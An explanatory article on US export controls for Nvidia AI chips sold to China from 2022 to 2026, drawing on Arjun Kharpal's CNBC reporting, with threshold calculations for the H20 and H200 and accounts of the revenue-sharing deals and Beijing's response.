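# Arjun Kharpal's CNBC reporting on US export controls and Nvidia's AI chips for China

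## Kharpal, the Biden-era chip rules and the chips Nvidia made for China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, a US company, leads the market in these chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). The restrictions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require permission first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, and a company that wants to ship a controlled chip must get an export licence for the country or customer concerned. The business news network CNBC has covered the dispute since the first limits. Its correspondent Arjun Kharpal wrote about it in July and December 2025, when the US government was deciding whether China could buy Nvidia's H20 and H200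 chips.

Kharpal is CNBC's senior technology correspondent, based in London. He writes for CNBC.com, reports for the television programme "Squawk Box Europe" and co-hosts the technology podcast "Beyond the Valley". He joined the network in 2013 and later spent three years in Guangzhou, in southern China, according to London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Arjun Kharpal*. He moved there in 2018 to open CNBC's bureau, according to the World Economic Forum's *Arjun Kharpal*. Those dates put the end of his posting about a year before the chip limits began.

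### The 2022 limits and the slower links

The first restriction came in a letter on 26 August 2022. The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely sends these letters, and uses them to require a licence for particular exports when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). The letter also covered future Nvidia chips, but only those that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips, Converge Digest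 reported.

Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in potential sales was at stake for the quarter. It told CNBC that it was working with Chinese customers to fill their orders with alternative products and might seek licences where those products were not sufficient. Burke and Benson reprint the statement in their timeline of the controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. On 1 September Nvidia disclosed that the government would let it continue the exports it needed to develop the H100, and fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year.

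In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the letter into a general rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second in total and whose computing power scored at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length allows chips designed for different lengths to be compared on one scale.

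The rule covered link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Slow links leave processors waiting, which makes training take longer. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep the computing power and slow only the links. Within weeks it did so with the A800, a version of the A100 for China that became public in November 2022. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. BIS had written its rule to cover chips that "are programmable to have" the faster rate, which would have ruled out a simple software lock. Nvidia closely followed that wording when it told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

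The H800, a similar adaptation of the H100, followed in March 2023. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the cloud units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, but declined to say how it differed from the original. Fortune (2023) put the link speed of both China chips below 600 gigabytes per second. TipRanks' *Nvidia (NASDAQ:NVDA) Dodges China Chip Restrictions with H800* gives the only more exact figure for the H800, about half the H100's rate, citing an unnamed industry source in China. Half would be 450 gigabytes per second, which is below the threshold, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence.

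By the summer of 2023, Washington was considering tighter limits, and Nvidia was publicly arguing against them. In August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that barring Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from China would mean a "permanent loss of an opportunity for the US industry" (Liao, 2023, *US Chip Industry Faces Permanent Loss of Opportunity in China*).

### October 2023: a limit on computing power alone

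The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. Reaching the limit of 4,800, now measured as total processing performance (TPP), was enough to restrict a chip, so slower links no longer exempted the A800 and H800. According to The Decoder, CNBC cited senior US officials in reporting that Nvidia could no longer sell either chip to China.

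Buyers could get around a limit on each chip's power by buying more, smaller chips. BIS therefore also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density limit covers small chips that stay under 4,800 TPP but have as much computing power per square millimetre as a banned chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the full thresholds. The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS would presumptively deny licences to export data-centre chips in this tier to China. The lower tier covers weaker chips, with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of data-centre chips in this tier could notify the government, which had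 25 days to allow the sale or require a licence. BIS wanted the lower tier because chips under the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

The rule also stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the controls through subsidiaries abroad, because the licence requirement now applied to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 remained uncontrolled. In December Nvidia released the RTX 4090D, a slower version of its top gaming card made for China, and said it had consulted the government extensively during development.

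The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. By then the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, long enough for the Chinese company DeepSeek to acquire chips that it later used to train its models.

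Nvidia initially told CNBC that, given worldwide demand, it did not expect a "near-term meaningful impact" on its results, according to Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*. Two weeks later, Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company might have to cancel more than $5 billion of orders from China. In November, Nvidia warned that sales to China and similar destinations would "decline significantly", King (2023) reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*. Its quarterly data-centre revenue was $14.5 billion. The forecasts are compatible because buyers elsewhere wanted the same chips, so Nvidia could lose much of its Chinese business without a noticeable fall in its total sales.

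### Why Nvidia could sell the H20

In December 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Singapore that the company was working with the US government on new products that would stay within the export limits. The most important was the H20, a much weaker version of the H100. The BIS formulas and the chips' published specifications show how it met the limits.

The rule defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of AI models. Makers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the specification sheet, unless that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and doubles the listed figure. BIS requires the figure without sparsity. Nvidia's page for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations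 per second at 8 bits with sparsity, so that figure must be halved. An Nvidia engineering post confirms that the figure assumes sparsity, since it lists one quintillion operations per second of "FP8 sparse" computing for 256 of the chips, or about 3,900 trillion each.

For the H100, then:

- TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² = 19.4

The area of 814 square millimetres comes from a table by Wccftech. For the H20, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

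- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 mm² = 2.9

Calculating the H20's density requires inferring that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100. Nvidia did not disclose the number of processor blocks, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reported a benchmark listing that showed 78 active out of a possible 144. This suggests that the H20 is a full-size Hopper chip with nearly half its blocks switched off.

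| Threshold in the October 2023 rule | H100 (TPP 15,832; density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Over the limit | Under |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Over the limit | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Already in the upper tier | TPP too low, by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Already in the upper tier | Density too low, by 0.3 |

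The H100 had more than three times the computing power at which the upper tier began. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes it as almost ten times over the limit, which matches the 1,600 threshold rather than the 4,800 one. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power and fell outside both tiers, so Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification.

With 1.4 per cent more computing power, the H20 would have reached 2,400 and entered the lower tier. Its size also kept its density down. BIS calculates density by dividing computing power by the whole area of the processor silicon, including idle blocks, so a large chip with much of it switched off has a low density. A chip smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same computing power would have exceeded the density threshold of 3.2. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which published the specifications before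 the launch, judged that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

### What the rule did not measure

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited a chip's memory, and the 2023 rule no longer counted link speed. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the A800's.

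This matters less for training (building a model from data) than for inference (running the finished model to answer requests). A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. A processor with slow memory often sits idle while it waits for data, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank quoted by Burke and Benson.

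A rough calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (70 gigabytes in all), shows the size of the effect. The H20 can read the whole model in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. For a single user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, despite having a fraction of the computing power. SemiAnalysis similarly put the H20 more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 in language-model inference.

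This advantage is limited because an operator can answer many users in one batch. One pass through memory then serves them all, but the arithmetic grows with the size of the batch. On these numbers, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100's at nearly 300. The H20 was far behind in training, which is mostly this kind of heavy arithmetic. But in early 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* described it as a chip that Chinese customers could use for training, at a pre-order price of $12,000 to $15,000.

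### Nvidia's China sales, and the last Biden rule

The H20 came too late to prevent a slump. In February 2024 Nvidia disclosed that China had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of its data-centre revenue (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*). The same week, Huang told Reuters that customers were testing two new chips for the Chinese market and that both complied with US export rules "without a license" (Nellis and Mo, 2024, *Nvidia has begun sampling two new AI chips for China market*). He assured investors that the redesigned products were not "software hackable in any way". Chinese demand for them was less certain, since sources told Reuters that the new range was inferior to comparable chips from Huawei.

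China, including Hong Kong, was Nvidia's third-largest market in the financial year 2023, most of which fell before the October 2022 rule. In the annual report of February 2025 it was fourth, behind the United States, Singapore and Taiwan. But that ranking is based on where customers are billed. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of revenue but less than 2 per cent of shipments, so the ranking is not a measure of how many chips ended up in China.

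In December 2024, BIS barred exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China. It was targeting memory as a separate component, which Chinese firms could have built into their own AI chips. Nvidia continued to sell the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of such memory.

The Biden administration's last chip rule, the "AI diffusion" rule of 13 January 2025, set national caps on imports of advanced AI chips for most of the world and exempted 18 allies. It also kept the existing block on China, Kachwala and Bajwa reported in *Nvidia faces revenue threat from new U.S. AI chip export curbs*. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the government reasoned that it could not police every buyer, so it would reduce the surplus of chips in other countries that might end up in China. Companies in the capped countries could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict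 compliance standards.

This time there was no new threshold for Nvidia to design a chip around. Fortune (2025) noted that the company could still sell its modified chips to China, and its objection was about the other markets. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, said the caps would do "nothing to promote national security" and would push the world towards alternative technologies. He urged President Biden not to pre-empt his successor.

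The caps, due to start on 15 May 2025, never took effect. On 7 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, confirmed that it would not enforce them. It told CNBC that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. The reversal changed little for the Chinese market, because the department had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 a month earlier.

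## The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed both messages the next day, and CNBC reported them in an article that NBC Miami republished as *Nvidia says it will record $5.5 billion charge tied to H20 processors*. According to Mobile World Live, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but Reuters reported that it was unclear how many licences, if any, the government would grant, in a story that Fidelity carried as *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials did not begin reviewing applications until late July.

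The government did not change the 2023 limits on computing power. Nvidia's April filing described a requirement that covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule did not measure either. CNBC's article wrongly described the H20 as having slower interconnections than the H100. Nvidia had reduced the chip's computing power but not its link speed, which matters because fast links make even weak chips useful in a supercomputer.

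US rules already restricted the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. According to TrendForce, Tencent had reportedly installed H20s in a facility for training a large AI model, possibly in breach of those rules. A group quoted by Reuters made a similar allegation about the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so that case is weak evidence about the H20. The government also imposed the licence requirement on the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's US rival AMD.

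In December, Kharpal wrote in *Nvidia can sell the more advanced H200 AI chip to China* that Nvidia had been "effectively banned from selling any semiconductors to China" earlier in the year. That is too broad, because the requirement stopped sales of Nvidia's main AI chip for China but left gaming chips below the limits legal. China also still provided a low single-digit percentage of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter after the ban.

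### The charge and the lost sales

News reports gave several different figures for the cost of the ban. Most of them appear in the results Nvidia published on 28 May 2025 for the quarter that ended on 27 April.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | The charge that Nvidia expected in April, as an upper estimate |
| $4.5 billion | The charge that Nvidia actually recorded ($4,538 million) |
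| $4.6 billion | H20 sales in the quarter before the licence requirement |
| $2.5 billion | Further H20 sales that Nvidia could not ship in the quarter |
| About $8 billion | H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the following quarter |

A company carries unsold goods on its books as an asset, usually at what it paid to make them. If it no longer expects to sell them, it must reduce their value and record the reduction as a cost, called a charge. Nvidia's charge also covered components it had already committed to buy. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the company had received no grace period to sell its stock and that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". The final charge was about $1 billion below the April estimate because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

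The charge reduced Nvidia's profit, while the $2.5 billion in lost sales reduced its revenue. Adding the two would overstate the damage, because both figures probably count some of the same chips, once at cost and once at their selling price. Without the charge, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61.0 per cent.

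Chinese demand was growing quickly when the requirement arrived. Nvidia sold or had orders for about $7.1 billion of H20s in one quarter, roughly half of the $12 billion to $15 billion that CNBC gave as an estimate for all of 2024. Nvidia had already subtracted the $8 billion from its outlook for the next quarter when Huang told CNN in June that the company would leave China out of its forecasts from then on.

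Nvidia's total revenue grew despite the forecast loss, rising from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion in the next quarter, while H20 sales fell by about $4 billion. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to one buyer outside China, Kress told investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company reversed $180 million of its earlier provision for unsold stock. Kress's statement in May that the chip had no other market was therefore slightly too pessimistic, though the sale replaced only a small part of the Chinese business.

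### Why the government changed its mind

Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Within days, Nvidia said it was again applying to sell the H20 and that the government had assured it that "licenses will be granted", according to The Star's *Nvidia says it will resume sales of 'H20' AI chips to China* (2025). Huang, who was in Beijing, gave the news to Chinese state television. Nvidia also announced a new chip for China that it said fully complied with the rules.

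Officials defended the decision on CNBC. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and pointed to the "huge strides" of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) recounted his argument that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning was that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch, and their spending would go to Nvidia rather than Huawei.

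Lutnick also said the resumption was part of negotiations with China over rare earths, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates their supply. His explanation makes it harder to treat the decision as a fresh judgement about the chip. The government could have wanted both to keep Chinese developers on American technology and to use the H20 in negotiations, but neither aim addresses the concern about supercomputers that it had raised in April.

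Critics disputed that the H20 was obsolete. Jack Burnham, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said it was "far more powerful than any chip that China can produce at scale", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, warned that American AI chips could strengthen the Chinese military and help the state suppress its citizens. Sacks was comparing the H20 with the newer chips Nvidia sold in the United States, while Burnham was comparing it with what China could make at scale. Chinese companies had few alternatives in large quantities, which made the H20 attractive enough to keep developers on Nvidia's platform but also useful to China.

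Rhodium Group identified a further problem with the policy. It depended on China accepting continued reliance on American technology, while Beijing was pursuing a policy of replacing foreign technology with its own.

### Kharpal's questions about buying time

Kharpal took up this conflict in July, when he put three questions to Pranay Kotasthane, deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Kotasthane published his answers in the institution's *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China*. In the first question, Kharpal started from Huang's argument that American technology had to be present in China to "win", and asked whether China would try to replace that technology anyway, so that the H20 would only give the country time to do so.

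Kotasthane agreed it would buy China time, but said it would also give US companies "some respite". He argued that without Chinese revenue, companies such as Nvidia would struggle to pay for the next round of research. He thought limits on the most advanced chips might be justifiable, but saw no strategic sense in extending them to weaker ones.

The financial part of this argument is weak for Nvidia itself. In the quarter when it took the $4.5 billion charge, the company spent $4.0 billion on research and development and still made a net profit of $18.8 billion. Kotasthane also called China Nvidia's largest market, although it ranked fourth by billing in the company's latest annual report. He cited Huang as saying that China was home to half of the world's AI developers. In CNBC's April article, Huang made the narrower claim that about half of AI researchers were from China and that many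 of them worked at US laboratories. Researchers in the United States would continue to use Nvidia's chips whatever happened to the H20.

His stronger argument concerned CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Kotasthane compared it with Intel's processors, which became the standard for personal computers. Rival designs such as Sun's SPARC and DEC's Alpha were technically just as good, he wrote, but developers and manufacturers had built too much around Intel's to abandon it. He later explained in the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) that CUDA has a similar effect because it comes with libraries, drivers, reference designs and a large body of shared knowledge. A company that switches to another maker's chips must rewrite and retest its software as well as replace its hardware.

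Kharpal's second question was whether China would struggle so much to catch up that it would still want or need Nvidia. Kotasthane talked mainly about business abroad, saying that Chinese companies would need Nvidia to deploy AI outside China because developers there knew CUDA. This is a narrower claim than saying that China needs Nvidia at home. High switching costs discourage companies from leaving Nvidia by choice, but they protect Nvidia less when one government cuts off the supply or another orders companies to buy domestic chips. Companies then have to switch, and once they have, they have less reason to return.

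The third question was what the decision meant for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which were trying to get ahead with their own models. Kotasthane replied that Chinese models were competitive despite the restrictions and good enough for domestic use. He thought the contest over which models and standards other countries adopted was more important, and that US companies had an advantage there. He did not estimate how much more training or inference the H20 would let the three companies do.

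The resulting article was almost certainly "Nvidia's China return buys time for Beijing to boost its chip drive". Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in CNBC* (2025), dated 22 July, lists it as the CNBC piece that quoted him. The headline reflects the point in his first answer that the sales would buy China time, but not his point there about the benefit to US companies.

### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

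Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences. He had first asked for 20 per cent, according to *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

CNBC reported on the consequences the same day, in an article republished as Newsio's *What Trump’s Nvidia and AMD China deal means for the world* (2025). Investors were fairly relaxed. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told CNBC that "85% of the revenue is better than zero" and wondered whether the companies would raise their prices by 15 per cent to compensate. They would need to raise them by about 17.6 per cent to keep the same revenue per chip, because the government would also take 15 per cent of the increase.

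In the article, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, warned that the government might later want a bigger cut, and in December it set a 25 per cent fee for the H200. Nick Patience of The Futurum Group, a research firm, said in the same article that he did not expect such deals to spread to sectors like software and services. But within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the arrangement as a possible model for other industries.

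Lawyers and security specialists had more serious objections. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence application. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called the deal "legally questionable". Two analysts in CNBC's article unintentionally showed why when one called the payment an "indirect tariff at source" and the other called it a "sort of 'tax'". The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but that defence is difficult to sustain if they could not get a licence without agreeing.

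The payment also weakened the case for the controls. Giving the Treasury 15 per cent of the proceeds does not make a sale that endangers national security any safer, and the government has little reason to require a licence for a sale that poses no such danger. A researcher quoted by The Sun feared that officials would have "an incentive to control things, to then extract a payment". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) described disbelief among security, economics and legal experts.

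Nvidia's statements about the deal were more cautious than the headlines. On 11 August it told reporters only that it followed the government's rules. On 27 August Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent, but that the government had not published a regulation codifying it. She said some Chinese customers had received licences in recent weeks, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. In its quarterly filing, quoted by Capital Brief, the company confirmed that it had earned no revenue from the licences. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reported that the company also warned in the filing that a government demand for a share could expose it to litigation and higher costs.

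At the end of August, the government's 15 per cent share of H20 sales to China had yielded nothing because there had been no sales. Kress estimated that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. She left these sales out of the official forecast, and Nvidia later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter.

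### Beijing discourages the purchases

By then, much of the resistance came from China. Beijing's first response to the July decision was low-key, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, but some Chinese commenters accused Washington of dumping weak chips now that domestic ones had caught up. Most analysts there expected renewed H20 sales to hurt Chinese chipmakers in the short term.

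At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. They said US experts had revealed that the chip could be shut down remotely and used to track its users' locations, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The suspicion was easier to understand because members of the US Congress had proposed in May that exported AI chips include a way to verify their location, but that proposal concerned future chips and was not evidence about the H20.

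CNN's *Why China got the AI chips it wanted* reported that Chinese officials also discouraged companies from using the H20, and linked this to Beijing's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry and its growing confidence in domestic products. Lutnick's remarks may have contributed. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese leaders had found them insulting and that regulators had responded by pressing companies to avoid the chip. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC that China faced a "conundrum", because it needed the chips for its AI ambitions but worried about backdoors and the added cost of the US fee.

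On 17 September the Financial Times reported that Beijing had gone further, with its internet regulator telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this new chip for China to comply with the US rules, so the obstacle to selling it was now Chinese policy. Huang, who was in London that day, told reporters that he was "disappointed" but that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. He added that China and the United States had larger agendas to work out.

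## The H200 approval of December 2025 and what followed

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The same terms applied to AMD's comparable MI325X, according to a legal analysis published by JD Supra. The H200 is a full-strength chip, unlike the H20, and belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell.

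Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, when they met in South Korea in October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He called the 25 per cent payment a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the US government charges the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters story published as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia could not ship directly from Taiwan, because the government relaxed its licensing policy only for chips exported from the United States. Taxing the chips as imports also avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on export taxes, which lawyers had cited against the 15 per cent deal on the H20.

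### How much stronger the H200 is

Published estimates of the H200's power range from about 6 to about 13 times that of the H20. The higher figure probably comes from a mismatch in the data sheets. Nvidia's listed 8-bit computing speed for the H200 assumes sparsity, while its figure for the H20 does not. Dividing the H200 figure by the H20 figure gives 13.4, but the ratio is 6.7 when neither assumes sparsity.

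| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second | 1.2 |
| Link speed | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second | 1.0 |

The H200's advantage over the H20 depends on the workload. In training, the H200 is nearly 6.7 times as fast. In inference for a single user, where memory bandwidth matters most, it is only about 20 per cent faster. The gap widens when an operator serves many people at once. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H200's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 200 simultaneous requests, compared with 37 for the H20.

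### Would Beijing want it?

In an article published on 9 December, the day after the announcement, Kharpal asked whether Beijing would want the H200 or let Chinese companies buy it. He gave reasons on both sides, drawing largely on three analysts who spoke to CNBC that day.

The main reason not to buy the H200 was China's policy of technological self-reliance. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research said the approval made US revenue possible again but that "the strategic train has already left the station". He considered it a liability for China to depend on Nvidia's chips while politics could interrupt the supply. The recent history of the H20 supported his view, since Washington had cut off that chip in April and then promised in July to release it.

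Domestic suppliers were the second reason. Huawei was combining its Ascend chips in very large clusters to approach Nvidia's performance, and Alibaba, Baidu and several startups were developing competing products. Kharpal also cited Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Huawei's AI chips were "probably comparable" to the H200 and told CNBC in June that Huawei could cover China's needs if Nvidia remained shut out. Huang's estimates are weak evidence about the chips, because he spent months lobbying for permission to sell in China and Huawei's strength was one of his best arguments.

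Ben Barringer of Quilter Cheviot expected Chinese demand for the H200 because it was better than the H20 and China did not have enough chips. He thought the large Chinese technology companies would use Nvidia and AMD chips if they could. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had described shortages across the semiconductor supply chain. Chinese manufacturers struggled to make the most advanced chips, and export controls kept them from getting some of the tools they needed.

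Shah also gave arguments for this side. He said that China had not yet increased its output of advanced chips with good performance and yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work), and that Huawei and others remained well behind Nvidia and AMD in performance and power efficiency. His first point was about China's long-term goal and this one was about what its factories could make in 2025, so the two are consistent. A government in that position has reason to allow in foreign chips for work that domestic chips do badly, but not so many that Chinese chipmakers lose their customers.

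George Chen of The Asia Group expected China's self-reliance strategy to last for the next five to ten years, and thought Nvidia had a good but temporary opportunity to sell the H200. The article's weakest evidence that Beijing would cooperate was Trump's statement that Xi had "responded positively". The Financial Times had already reported that China would limit access to the chip.

### The January rule

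On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumptively denied licences for chips of this class. It would now judge applications case by case if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

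The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 threshold for the upper tier of the 2023 rule. The H200 reaches only about three-quarters of the new ceiling, which was more likely set to fit AMD's MI325X, whose published speed gives it a TPP of about 20,900. The bandwidth ceiling also filled the gap that the Biden-era rules had left on memory.

An exporter must meet several conditions to qualify:

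- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access.

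The first condition works against chips like the H20. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so the cap, set at half of those sales, would be zero. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so it treated an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia more strictly than one in Shanghai.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials had made much the same case for the H20 in July. But they had also defended the H20 as obsolete, an argument that was harder to make for the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power.

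Despite opposition from the Trump White House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 on 21 January for a bill that would require licences for exports of certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026).

### Licences from Washington, limits from Beijing

Before BIS released its rule, White House adviser David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China paused orders. Nvidia restarted production in March, but Huang said in May that the company had "largely conceded" China to Huawei.

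US licences were not the obstacle by then. As of 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in the Associated Press story *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two chipmakers had applied to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

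Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in the technology publication The Information, cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia described a process of more than half a year with strict conditions and limited volumes. The committee's figures show that BIS had approved a large number of chips within four months of the rule.

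On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training, The Information reported. The total might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This division is close to the policy Shah's remarks implied. It also suits the H200, which improves on the H20 far more in training than in inference for a single user.

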